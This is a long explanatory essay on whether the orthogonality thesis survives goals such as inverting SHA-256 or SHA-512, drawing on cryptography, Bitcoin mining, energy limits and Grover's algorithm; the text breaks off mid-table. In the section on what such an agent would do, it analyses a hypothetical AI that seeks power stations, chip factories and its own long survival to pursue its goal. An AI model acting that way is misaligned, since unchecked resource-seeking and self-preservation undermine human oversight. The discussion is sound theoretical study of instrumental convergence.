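# One-way functions and the strong orthogonality thesis: goals that no intelligence can achieve efficiently

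## The orthogonality thesis and one-way functions

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. A very capable machine might want to cure diseases or to make paperclips, and we couldn't tell which from its intelligence alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis in a widely used form in 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his writing on the risks of advanced AI, defends a stronger version.

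Some goals seem to pose a problem for the thesis. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short, fixed-length string of bits called the file's digest. Computing the digest takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to find an input that produces a given digest (a preimage) with any realistic amount of computing, and most cryptographers expect that nobody ever will. An agent whose only goal is to find an input with an all-zero digest will apparently fail, however intelligent it is. Whether that counts against orthogonality depends on the version of the thesis and on what cryptographers mean by "one-way", which is weaker than people often suppose.

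### Bostrom's thesis and Yudkowsky's strong form

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal, so being good at such searches doesn't determine what the plans are for. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never minds any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit argues that such a man is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and the thesis is about planning.

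The hedges cover a few real exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a very complex goal, because complex goals take up memory. For an agent to "have" a goal, the goal may also need to be connected to how the agent makes decisions, which takes processing power. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he is claiming only logical possibility. In practice, giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal could be very hard, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

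Computational difficulty isn't among these exceptions and doesn't need to be, because Bostrom is asking which agents could exist, and an agent can want something it never gets. One of his examples is a machine that calculates the decimal places of pi indefinitely. The agent that wants an all-zero digest also fits his account. It can check whether a candidate works by running the hash function once, and it can plan ways to find one, such as building computers or studying mathematics.

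Yudkowsky's version of the thesis explicitly refers to difficulty. His Arbital entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, part of an online reference work on AI alignment, separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form starts from a goal we could plainly work out how to pursue, such as making paperclips, and infers that some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or lacking in self-knowledge. If U is a function that scores outcomes, say by counting paperclips, the strong form holds that the thinking a U-maximising agent has to do is exactly as hard as working out which policies lead to high U.

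He also puts this in terms of aliens who offer to pay for paperclips. An agent that simply wants a high score can be at least as good at getting one as you, or a superintelligent version of you, would be if paid. This version makes it easier to see how the strong form could be false. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only by never noticing that they are pointless. It would then have a permanent gap in its self-understanding, and a hired superintelligence without that gap could outthink it.

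Yudkowsky counts only the search for actions that achieve a goal as part of its difficulty. If agents turned out to have special trouble staying committed to U, or building successors that share it, he would count that as evidence against the thesis, because including it in the goal's difficulty would make the thesis true by definition. He excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. He accepts that some goals are intractable for everyone. His example is a goal involving the hash function SHA-512, and he judges that goal's difficulty by asking whether we could achieve it if someone offered us a vast reward.

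The strong thesis doesn't specify exactly how efficiently an agent must pursue its goal. In the comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky suggested 95 per cent of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. One commenter had assumed a stricter standard, with efficiency approaching 100 per cent as systems grow more sophisticated, and thought Yudkowsky far too confident in either case. The commenter worried about overhead, since a large mind might have to work to suppress internal processes that promote their own spread, or to send information about a complex goal to every part of the system, which a simpler goal wouldn't require. These are serious objections to the strong thesis, but they have nothing to do with hash functions and would also apply to goals that are easy to achieve.

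### Three claims about hard goals

Arguments that bring hash functions into this debate often conflate three claims. The success claim is that for every goal there is an agent that achieves it efficiently. The parity claim is that for every goal, an agent that wants it for its own sake can do about as well as an equally equipped agent that pursues it for pay. The single-planner claim is that one fixed planner, given any goal as input, does about as well as an agent specialised for that goal.

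The success and parity claims both have the form "for every goal there is an agent", so the agent may change with the goal. The single-planner claim has the form "there is a planner such that, for every goal", so a single design must work for paperclips, theorems and hash targets. The success claim concerns how well an agent achieves the goal, while the parity claim concerns how well it does compared with another agent that has the same computing power and information.

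Yudkowsky's strong form is nearest to the parity claim, and he comes close to stating that claim in his story about paying aliens. He explicitly declines to assert the single-planner claim. His thesis requires only that the whole space of designs contain "at least one possible agent" for a goal, and he mentions a design that can't take every goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and nobody could easily adapt it to care about large diamonds in the outside world. A critic may well read the success claim into the opening line of the Arbital article, which says there can be "arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal", but an agent can pursue a goal without achieving it. A sceptical commenter on the article made much the same distinction, complaining that the argument from tractability seemed to be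 about how hard goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold.

One-way functions challenge each claim in a different way. They challenge the success claim directly, because inverting one is a clear, easily checked goal that perhaps no agent can achieve efficiently. A hard search isn't enough to refute the parity claim, because an agent paid to pursue the goal faces the same search as an agent that wants it. A critic would have to find a hard goal on which being paid helps or wanting the goal hurts. The single-planner claim is vulnerable to differences in what agents know. Some hard functions have a trapdoor, secret information that makes them easy to invert, and a specialised agent might have that secret built in while a general planner receives only a description of the goal. Whether that counts as a difference in ability or in equipment depends on the particular goal.

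### What makes a function one-way

Informally, a one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. The usual formal definition, in substance the one that Liu and Pass (2023), in *On One-way Functions and the Worst-case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, give, runs as follows. A function f that takes bit strings to bit strings is one-way if an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time and if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm A and every polynomial p,

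Pr[ A(1ⁿ, f(x)) ∈ f⁻¹(f(x)) ] < 1/p(n)

for all sufficiently large n. Here x is a random string of n bits, f⁻¹(f(x)) is the set of all inputs that f sends to the same output as x, and 1ⁿ is a string of n ones, which tells A how long the original input was.

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The school method for multiplying two n-bit numbers takes roughly n² steps, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Trial division, the obvious way to factor an n-bit number, can take 2 to the power n/2 steps, so two extra bits double the work. At 200 bits, multiplication takes about 40,000 steps, while trial division can take 2¹⁰⁰. Not every polynomial-time algorithm is fast in practice, as Vadhan concedes in *Computational Complexity*, but the class has the advantage that it doesn't seem to change with computing technology.

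Multiplying two primes of equal length is a standard candidate for a one-way function. It also shows why the definition requires inversion to be hard on random inputs. If we allowed arbitrary whole numbers instead of primes, three quarters of the products would be even, and halving an even number splits it into two factors. A problem with a few hard cases and many easy ones is of no use here. When inversion is hard on random inputs, anyone can produce hard cases with known answers by picking x at random and computing f(x).

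A doesn't have to recover x itself, because any preimage counts as a correct answer. A function that sends every string to zero is therefore trivial to invert, even though its output doesn't reveal which string went in, so throwing information away doesn't make a function one-way. The string of ones ensures that A has time to write down an answer. Consider the function that outputs the length of its input in binary. For a million-bit input, the output is only 20 bits long, and an algorithm whose time budget depended on those 20 bits might not have time to write down a million-bit preimage. The function would then count as hard to invert only because its output is short. With the string of ones, A's budget grows with n, and it can invert the function by printing n zeros.

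The algorithm A is probabilistic, meaning that it may toss coins, so it can guess. A blind guess inverts a one-to-one function with chance 1 in 2ⁿ, so the definition can't require that A never succeeds. It requires that A's chance of success eventually drop below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n¹⁰ and so on for every polynomial. The chance of a blind guess succeeding is low enough. For example, it is below 1/n¹⁰ for every n from 59 onward. A chance of 1/n³ would be too high. At n = 100 that is one in a million, so an attacker who collected a million outputs could expect to invert one of them. Vadhan calls a chance "negligible" if it eventually falls below every such bound.

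The phrase "for all sufficiently large n" allows f to be easy to invert on short inputs. Somebody could store a table of f on every input of up to 20 bits, about two million entries, and invert f perfectly at those lengths. The function can still be one-way, because the table is useless for inputs of 21 bits or more.

### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

People loosely use "breaking the hash" to describe three different searches. A toy hash function helps distinguish them. Let the digest of a whole number be the last digit of the sum of its digits, so 352 has digest 0 because 3 + 5 + 2 = 10.

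A preimage search is a search for a number with a given digest. If the digest is 7, both 25 and 7 work. A second-preimage search starts from an input, such as 352, and the goal is to find a different number with the same digest, such as 325. In a collision search, the goal is to find any two numbers that share a digest, such as 12 and 21. All three searches take seconds with a toy function. The US standards agency NIST's *Hash Functions* specifies that each search should be computationally infeasible for a real hash function, with a randomly chosen digest in the preimage case.

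Collisions are the easiest of these to find, because the searcher can choose both inputs. If n-bit digests behave like random strings, hitting a given digest takes on the order of 2^n tries, but finding a collision takes only about 2^(n/2), for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. NIST rates SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit digests, at 160 bits of strength against preimage searches and less than 80 bits against collisions. So finding a collision doesn't show that anyone can hit a chosen digest, and it doesn't help an agent that wants a particular one.

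Anyone who can find second preimages can find collisions by choosing the first input themselves. Collision resistance implies preimage resistance only if the function compresses its input substantially, as Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004) show in detail in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*. The function that returns its input unchanged, for example, has no collisions but is trivial to invert. Suppose instead that a function maps 256 bits to 128, and that someone has a method for finding preimages. They can pick a random input, compute its digest and apply the method to that digest. A typical digest has about 2¹²⁸ preimages, so the method will almost certainly return a different input with the same digest, which is a collision.

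### Inverting faster than brute force

By definition, a one-way function cannot be inverted in polynomial time. The definition still allows inversion by methods that are slower than polynomial time but much faster than brute force, which tries candidates one after another without using any structure in the problem. People therefore overstate the definition when they say, as they often do, that a one-way function can be inverted only by brute force.

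Factoring lies in that space. The best known algorithms are far faster than trial division but still far from polynomial, so multiplying two primes remains a good candidate for a one-way function. A hypothetical function whose fastest inversion takes n to the power log₂ n steps can also be one-way, because that number outgrows every polynomial. At n = 256, inverting it would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, while trying every 256-bit input would take 2²⁵⁶, which is 2¹⁹² times as many.

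Liu and Pass define two stronger kinds of one-way function. Quasi-polynomially secure functions resist attacks that run for n to the power c·log n steps, for some constant c, and subexponentially secure functions resist attacks that run for 2 to the power nᶜ steps. No one knows whether the existence of ordinary one-way functions implies that these stronger kinds exist. So even a proof that one-way functions exist wouldn't show that any of them can be broken only by brute force.

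To get "no better than brute force", one has to assume that the hash function behaves like a random one, as if 256 coin tosses had set each input's digest. Under that assumption, a searcher who tries one input learns nothing about the inputs not yet tried. Each new try hits the target with chance 1 in 2²⁵⁶, and q tries succeed with chance at most q/2²⁵⁶. Intelligence gives no advantage beyond faster or more numerous tries, because there is no structure to find. SHA-256, however, is a short public program, and somebody might one day find a pattern in it. The assumption that it has no exploitable pattern is an unproven but widely used hardness assumption, and it is a good deal stronger than the assumption that some function is one-way.

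The formal definition also fits SHA-256 poorly because it is asymptotic. It describes what happens as n grows without limit, but SHA-256 has 256-bit digests and no n to increase. Running through 2²⁵⁶ candidates takes a fixed number of steps, and any fixed number, however large, counts as polynomial by the asymptotic standard. A more useful measure for SHA-256 is the best chance of success for a given amount of computing on a given kind of machine. Vadhan calls this approach concrete security and describes most cryptographic hash functions as apparently "finite analogues of one-way functions" in that sense.

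Even a concrete definition must specify what is random. Rogaway and Shrimpton treat a hash function as one member of a family, selected by a key, and ask whether the key and the target digest are random or fixed. Fixing the key and drawing the target at random suits a standard function like SHA-1, which is a single fixed function. They point out that fixing both makes no sense, because a trivial attacker, a program that simply prints the right answer, would then succeed.

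The goal of finding an input whose SHA-256 digest is all zeros fixes both the function and the target. If any such input exists, so does a tiny agent with that input already in its memory, and the success claim is true for this goal if "there is an agent" is read literally. Critics who offer hash targets as counterexamples presumably mean something more demanding, either an agent that someone could find a way to build or a method that works on targets its designers didn't know beforehand. The formal definition captures the second meaning by drawing x at random, since no agent can store the answers to 2²⁵⁶ possible targets.

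### One-way functions and P versus NP

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle the best-known open problem in computer science by showing that P and NP are different. Roughly, P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If f is easy to compute, inverting it belongs to NP, because we can check a supposed preimage by computing f on it and comparing the result with the given output. If P equalled NP, there would also be a fast way to find preimages, so f wouldn't be one-way. Since no one has proved that P and NP are different, Goldreich, in *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography*, describes the gap on which much of modern cryptography rests as conjectured and not known.

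On 23 November 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP differs from VNP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP in which the computations are sums and products of polynomials. Proving that VP and VNP differ doesn't settle P versus NP, as Anthropic's paper states. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that proof-checking software had accepted Anthropic's proof but that, according to the company, no human mathematician had yet checked it. Experts differ on how much closer this brings a solution to P versus NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford, cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*,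 thinks the results may help but that the larger problem will probably need new approaches.

A proof of P ≠ NP would not prove that one-way functions exist. It would show that every fast algorithm for some NP problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be so rare that nobody could produce one. For example, subset sum, the problem of finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total, is NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. Vadhan lists it as a candidate one-way function, but he doesn't regard NP-completeness as convincing evidence, because NP-completeness concerns the worst inputs and a one-way function has to be hard to invert on random ones. Liu and Pass trace the question of whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness back to the 1976 work that introduced one-way functions, and they describe it as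 still wide open. If there are no one-way functions, many goals that now look hopeless would be reachable in polynomial time.

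## Searching for SHA-256 inputs, from Bitcoin mining to a full preimage

Bitcoin mining, which began in 2009, is an enormous search for inputs whose SHA-256 digests begin with a long run of zeros. This is a weaker version of the all-zero goal, so miners' results give a good idea of how far money and engineering can get with this kind of problem.

### How mining works

Bitcoin records its transactions in a public chain of blocks, and a miner who finds a valid new block earns new coins. *Block Chain*, in Bitcoin's developer documentation, lists six fields in each block's 80-byte header: a version number, the digest of the previous block's header, a digest that summarises the new block's transactions (the Merkle root), the time, a compressed form of a number called the target, and a 32-bit number called the nonce, which miners can set to any value.

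For each try, the miner's machine applies SHA-256 to the header and then to the result. It reads the final 256 bits as a whole number. If that number is no larger than the target, the block is valid and the miner broadcasts it. Otherwise, the machine changes the nonce and tries again. A fast machine of 2023 makes 320 trillion tries a second, so it gets through all of the roughly 4.3 billion nonces in about 13 microseconds. The miner then has to change something else, such as the time or the transaction that pays out the reward, which changes the Merkle root. Anyone can check a winning header by computing this double hash once.

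If the target is T, each try has about a T/2²⁵⁶ chance of success, so a miner needs 2²⁵⁶/T tries on average, as *Bitcoin Developer Reference* sets out. Failed tries bring the miner no closer to success. Blocks arrive every ten minutes on average, but about one in 400 takes more than an hour, and after an hour without a block, the expected wait is still another ten minutes.

Bitcoin's software resets the target every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, to keep the average time between blocks at ten minutes. Miners usually quote the "difficulty" instead of the target. Difficulty 1 is the original task of 2009, finding a digest with 32 leading zero bits, and a difficulty of D means D × 2³² tries on average (*Bitcoin mining difficulty*, 2026). BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that the difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, because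 the previous 2,016 blocks had taken 13 days instead of 14. A block now takes about 6.2 × 10²³ tries on average, or roughly 2⁷⁹, so a valid digest starts with about 79 zero bits. The network has to make about 1.04 × 10²¹ tries a second to average one block every ten minutes. Analysts infer the actual rate from the difficulty and the time that blocks take, because nobody counts the tries.

### From 79 zero bits to 256

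Each additional zero bit required halves the number of digests that qualify, so it doubles the work. Bitcoin required 60 zero bits in October 2013, according to *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (Courtois, Grajek and Naik, 2013). The network of November 2026 could find such a digest in about a millisecond.

| Leading zero bits | Average time at the rate of November 2026 |
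|---|---|
| 32 (2009) | 4 trillionths of a second |
| 60 (October 2013) | 1 thousandth of a second |
| 79 (November 2026) | 10 minutes |
| 89 | 1 week |
| 99 | 19 years |
| 129 | 21 billion years |
| 256 | 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ years |

At 129 bits, the wait is already longer than the age of the universe. A full preimage takes 2²⁵⁶ tries on average, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. The network makes about 2⁹⁵ tries in a year, so its chance of hitting a given digest in that time is 1 in 2¹⁶¹. If the miners doubled their hardware, the chance would be 1 in 2¹⁶⁰.

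Mining with a target of zero would be almost the same as the all-zero goal. *Block Chain* mentions that a header's hash could equal zero "in theory, at least". One difference is that miners hash each header twice. Chips that hashed only once per try might make about twice as many tries in the same time, which saves one bit of work.

The double hash also makes it uncertain whether a solution exists. The second SHA-256 takes only 256-bit digests as input, and there are 2²⁵⁶ of those. If the function behaves like a random one, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them maps to zero, in which case no header could have an all-zero hash. A single SHA-256 can take much longer inputs. Each digest has an average of 2²⁵⁶ preimages among 512-bit inputs alone, so an ordinary preimage is practically certain to exist.

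### Cheaper tries and fewer tries

Between 2009 and 2026, the average number of tries needed to mine a block grew from 2³² to 2⁷⁹, which is 47 doublings. Miners kept up by spending less on each try and making far more of them. As far as anyone knows, they haven't reduced the number of tries needed to meet a given target.

Most of the savings came from hardware. The first miners used ordinary computer processors (CPUs). By October 2010 some had switched to graphics chips (GPUs), which do many simple operations in parallel, and in 2011 some moved to chips that owners can rewire for a particular task (FPGAs). From 2013 manufacturers delivered chips that do nothing except hash (ASICs). Courtois and colleagues estimate that a billion tries a second takes about 4,000 watts with CPUs, 210 with a GPU, 50 with an FPGA and 0.35 with an ASIC. The ASIC figure comes from a manufacturer's advertisement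 for a machine it hadn't yet shipped. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, estimates that the switch from CPUs to GPUs improved efficiency about sixfold, well below the factor of 19 that these figures imply.

The newest machine in MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware* uses about 9 joules per trillion tries, or 0.009 watts on the same scale. That makes it about 440,000 times as efficient as the CPUs, a gain of nearly 19 bits. Further gains will probably be harder. Neumueller finds that progress has slowed noticeably since 2020, as chipmakers approach the physical limits of shrinking circuits.

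The other 28 bits came from using more electricity. At difficulty 1, the network needed only about seven million tries a second, which a few processor cores could make using about 29 watts. If every machine on the network today were as efficient as MiningBoard's newest, the network would draw more than 9 gigawatts. The real figure must be higher, because many miners run older machines.

Clever programming has helped much less. SHA-256 processes its input in chunks of 64 bytes, so hashing an 80-byte header takes two runs of the function's core routine, and hashing the result again takes a third run. The nonce is in the second chunk, so a miner can process the first chunk once and reuse the result for every nonce. With this and some smaller tricks, Courtois and colleagues cut the average from three runs per try to at most 1.89, a reduction of 37 per cent, or two thirds of a bit.

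A later trick, AsicBoost, shares work between different headers. Before SHA-256 mixes a chunk into its running result, it expands the chunk into a list of 64 words. Two headers usually differ in both chunks, because the Merkle root lies across the boundary between the chunks. *AsicBoost* (Hanke, 2016) describes how to prepare headers that differ only in the first chunk, so that a machine can expand the second chunk once for all of them. This expansion makes up roughly a quarter of the repeated work. Sharing it between two headers saves 12.5 per cent of that work, sharing it between four saves 18.75 per cent, and no number of headers can save more than 25 per cent.

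Hanke calculated these savings from the structure of the algorithm. When the hardware maker Bitmain released software to enable AsicBoost in its Antminer S9 in October 2018, CoinDesk's *Bitmain's Latest Bitcoin Miner Update Activates Controversial 'AsicBoost'* (2018) gave the usual estimate of a 20 per cent gain. The software firm Braiins, cited by Crypto Mining Blog, said AsicBoost cut the S9's power use by about 13 per cent, which is equivalent to a fifth of a bit.

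Somebody might instead discover a method that needs fewer tries, such as a way to tell from a header which nonces are more likely to give small digests. The discoverer could become very rich. At the prices and rewards that BTC Mining Markets reports for late November 2026, miners were competing for about $27 million worth of new coins a day. Courtois and colleagues doubt that trial and error is the only way to mine, and they expect somebody to find a substantially better method eventually. Their own improvements, though, only reduce the computation needed for each try, and they describe their success as moderate.

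Nobody is known to have found a shortcut in 17 years of mining, which is some evidence that SHA-256 has no easy one. It isn't conclusive, because a miner with a secret method would find more blocks, and everybody else would assume the miner had more machines. Cryptographers haven't published a shortcut either, except against weakened versions. Amy, Di Matteo and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the cost of generic quantum pre-image attacks on SHA-2 and SHA-3*, knew of no preimage attack for ordinary computers that beats brute force on any function in SHA-256's family.

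### The energy for 2²⁵⁶ tries

Today's best machines use about 9 × 10⁻¹² joules per try, so 2²⁵⁶ tries would take about 10⁶⁶ joules. Better machines could use much less, but in 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. Bennett (2011) explains why in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. The laws of physics don't let a closed system merge two states, so the difference between them must end up outside the memory, usually as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 joules per bit, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

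At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. A machine that erased only one bit per try, at this minimum energy, would use about 300 billion times less energy per try than today's best, a further gain of about 38 bits. This assumption is very generous, since an ordinary hash calculation overwrites thousands of bits.

Even so, 2²⁵⁶ tries would take 3.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. The Sun's entire mass is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules by E = mc², so the search would require converting the mass of about 19 million Suns entirely into energy, which nobody knows a practical way to do. The Sun will release less than a thousandth of its mass as light, so some 28 billion such stars would have to shine for their whole lifetimes to supply enough energy.

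For a 512-bit digest, the same calculation gives 3.8 × 10¹³¹ joules. The ordinary matter in the observable universe has a mass of around 1.5 × 10⁵³ kilograms, equivalent to about 10⁷⁰ joules, so the search would need about 10⁶¹ times that much energy. Converting all of that matter to energy would power only about 2³⁰⁸ tries. On these assumptions, an agent that controlled a galaxy could find a 256-bit preimage, but no agent could find a 512-bit one.

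These totals aren't strict minimums, however, because they depend on the temperature, and the universe gets colder as it expands. An agent that waited until the temperature had halved would need half as much energy.

More importantly, a computer needn't erase anything during most of its work. Landauer's limit doesn't apply to reversible steps, such as adding one to a counter, where the result determines the previous value. Bennett points out that any deterministic computation can consist entirely of reversible steps if the machine keeps a copy of its input. In a hash search, the machine could compute a candidate's digest, check it against the target, run the calculation backwards to clear its working memory, and add one to the candidate. Bennett and others have described idealised machines whose energy use per step approaches zero as they run more slowly.

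Some critics think that every operation, reversible or not, must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. If they were right, the totals above would be true minimums for searches that make 2²⁵⁶ tries. Bennett believes that models of reversible machines have largely overcome this objection. He concedes, though, that most discussions leave out hardware errors, and a search this long would have to correct many of them, which takes energy. A reversible machine would also still have to make all 2²⁵⁶ tries, and it saves energy by making them slowly, which would lengthen a search that already takes 10⁴⁸ years.

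### Grover's algorithm

A quantum computer could also reduce the number of steps by using Grover's algorithm, a general search method that finds one item among N in roughly √N steps. With 2²⁵⁶ candidates, it would need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

The computer starts with a superposition in which every candidate has the same amplitude, 1/2¹²⁸. The square of a candidate's amplitude is the chance that a measurement will return that candidate. In each round, the computer runs the hash function on the whole superposition, flips the sign of the amplitude of a candidate that matches the target, and reflects all the amplitudes about their average. In the early rounds, this adds about 2/2¹²⁸ to the match's amplitude. After about 0.79 × 2¹²⁸ rounds, that amplitude is close to one, and a measurement will almost certainly return the match. The number of rounds is only about the square root of the number of candidates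 because each round adds a roughly fixed amount to the amplitude, while the chance of success grows with the amplitude's square.

At one erased bit per step, 2¹²⁸ steps at 3 kelvins would take about 10¹⁶ joules. The Bitcoin network uses that much energy in less than two weeks. So the comparison with 19 million Suns applies only to searches that try candidates one at a time.

In practice, Grover's algorithm would take far more computation than the step count suggests, because quantum bits are very prone to errors and ordinary processors would have to work constantly to detect and correct them. Amy and colleagues designed a circuit for finding SHA-256 preimages and estimated the resources needed to run it with a standard method of error correction. It would need about 6,200 error-corrected quantum bits and run for 2^153.8 correction cycles. If maintaining one such bit for one cycle takes as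 much computation as one hash, which they admit is an arbitrary assumption, the total is equivalent to 2^166.4 hashes. That is up to 275 billion times more than the step count implies, though still about 2^90 times less than brute force. They caution that advances in quantum computing could invalidate their assumptions.

The bigger problem is time. At ten million cycles a second, a speed that Amy and colleagues consider achievable, one machine would need about 6 × 10³¹ years. Splitting the candidates among four machines would only double the speed, because searching a quarter of the candidates takes half as many steps as searching them all. Finishing within a year would take about 4 × 10⁶³ machines.

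Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on Grover's square-root speedup by more than a constant factor if it uses the hash function only as a black box, trying inputs and looking at outputs. To do better, an algorithm must exploit structure in the problem. Shor's algorithm does this to factor numbers in polynomial time, so multiplying primes is a candidate one-way function only against ordinary computers. Nobody knows of any comparable structure in SHA-256. Designers can also cancel Grover's advantage by doubling the length of the digest. Finding a preimage for a 512-bit digest would take about 2²⁵⁶ quantum steps, which would again require 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules at one erased bit per step.

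### What an agent with this goal would do

For the agent that wants only an all-zero digest, some options are better than others, even though nothing it can do today gives it a realistic hope of success. Twice as many tries give it twice the chance, so if it maximises that chance, it will prefer two power stations to one. It will also want to build chip factories and to survive for a very long time.

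Bostrom argues more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek resources, better technology and their own survival, because these are useful for almost any goal. A hash target is an especially clear case because an agent that wants a preimage could use more energy at every scale up to millions of stars, while one that wanted a thousand paperclips could do nearly everything it cared about with a modest factory.

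A competent agent probably wouldn't begin by hashing, though. A year of work by the whole Bitcoin network would give it about a 3 in 10⁴⁹ chance of success. If the agent thought a year of mathematical research had a one in a trillion chance of finding a serious flaw in SHA-256, research would be more than 10³⁶ times as promising. It would also do well to wait for more efficient machines before building a huge number of them. It might sensibly pursue its goal for centuries without trying a single input.

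This argument assumes that the agent acts on even minute probabilities. If it treated every chance below one in 10²⁰ as zero, it would see no difference between a year of mining and a year of doing nothing. The argument also assumes that the agent has practically no other interests. If it cared about a tidy desk even 10⁻⁴⁰ times as much as it cared about the preimage, it would rather tidy the desk than spend the year mining. This is less of a problem for research, because its chance of success, though small, may not be absurdly small.

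Bitcoin miners hash for money and stop when mining pays badly. This agent wants digests for their own sake, so it would not have that reason to stop. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that by late July 2026 mining difficulty had fallen 19.9 per cent from its November 2025 peak, as miners shut down machines and redirected their power capacity to AI data centres. One mining company, Hut 8, had signed AI contracts worth 26.6 billion dollars.

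The sites and electricity supplies that the miners had acquired for hashing turned out to be just as good for AI. They couldn't reuse their hashing chips, because an ASIC is efficient only at the one task it is built for. An agent accumulating land and power stations for a preimage search would therefore look much like one with a quite different goal, at least until it started ordering hashing chips.

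## Yudkowsky's SHA-512 goal and the payment test

Yudkowsky's example of a hopeless goal is much harder than Bitcoin mining. In the Arbital entry, which he wrote with other editors, he imagines an agent that wants the SHA-512 hash of "a digitized representation of the quantum state of the universe" to be 0 as often as possible. SHA-512 is related to SHA-256 and produces 512-bit digests. He writes that we couldn't figure out how to do this even if aliens offered to pay us.

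He compares this goal with two others. One is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which we couldn't do for any payment because the goal contradicts itself. The other is to make paperclips, which we could easily work out how to do if the aliens paid us. He sums up these cases with the slogan that agents are as tractable as their goals.

The apple goal and the hash goal are hopeless for different reasons. No arrangement of apples can satisfy the apple goal, as its wording makes clear. Every policy scores zero, so an agent with this goal has no reason to prefer one action to another. The hash goal can almost certainly be satisfied. If SHA-512 behaves like a random function, about one in 2⁵¹² possible states of the universe has an all-zero digest, and there are vastly more than 2⁵¹² possible states. The difficulty is finding such a state and bringing it about, which a mathematical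 discovery might make easier.

### Why the universe's digest is so hard to control

Somebody would first have to find a description of a universe whose digest is zero. Brute force would take about 2⁵¹² tries. Even if each try erased only one bit, all the ordinary matter in the observable universe could not power that many.

A complete description of the universe's quantum state would be too long for SHA-512, which accepts inputs of fewer than 2¹²⁸ bits. Describing the joint quantum state of n two-state particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for each combination of their states, so even 128 particles are too many. Yudkowsky obviously wasn't writing a specification, and a coarser description of the universe could fit.

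Even with a coarser description, the agent would have to know the whole state exactly. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest, so a description with a single wrong bit is useless. By contrast, an agent that miscounts its paperclips by 1 per cent is still doing nearly as well as it thinks. No measurement can reveal the complete unknown quantum state of a single system, and measuring usually disturbs it. Light from the most distant regions also hasn't reached the agent. So the agent couldn't tell whether it had succeeded, whereas anyone can check a Bitcoin header in a fraction of a second.

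The agent would need to control only a small part of the universe, provided it somehow knew everything about the rest. Suppose it has 520 switches and knows exactly what state everything else will be in at noon. The switches have 2⁵²⁰ settings, and about 2⁸, or 256, of these should give an all-zero digest. The switches do the same job as the nonce in a Bitcoin header. The agent would still have to find a setting that works. Flipping a switch also releases a little heat, and the agent would have to predict the effects of that heat to the last bit.

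The agent is part of the universe it is trying to hash. Its calculations change its memory, which is part of the input, so by the time it has worked out that some setting gives zero, the input has changed. This isn't a contradiction like the one about the apples. "This sentence contains thirty-six letters" describes itself and is true, because there happens to be a number whose name has the right length. Similarly, the agent needs a setting that gives zero when combined with its own memory of having chosen that setting. But a machine inside the universe can't store a complete description of the universe, including itself, unless the description can be compressed a great deal.

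The agent is also very unlikely to succeed by luck. If we had computed a new digest at every Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, since the Big Bang, we would have computed about 8 × 10⁶⁰ digests. The expected number of all-zero digests among them is about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁴. Unlike a miner, the agent gains practically nothing by working harder, because the universe changes state whether or not the agent acts.

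A cleaner version of the goal doesn't involve the universe. Somebody picks a random 1,024-bit string, computes its SHA-512 digest, destroys the string and gives the digest to the agent. The agent wants any input with that digest. Such an input certainly exists, because the destroyed string was one. The agent only has to print its answer, and its own memory isn't part of the input. Its designers can't have stored the answer, because nobody chose the target until they had finished building the agent. The only remaining difficulty is inverting the function.

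| Goal | Does any outcome satisfy it? | Can the agent check? | Does more effort help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Yes | Yes, by counting | Yes |
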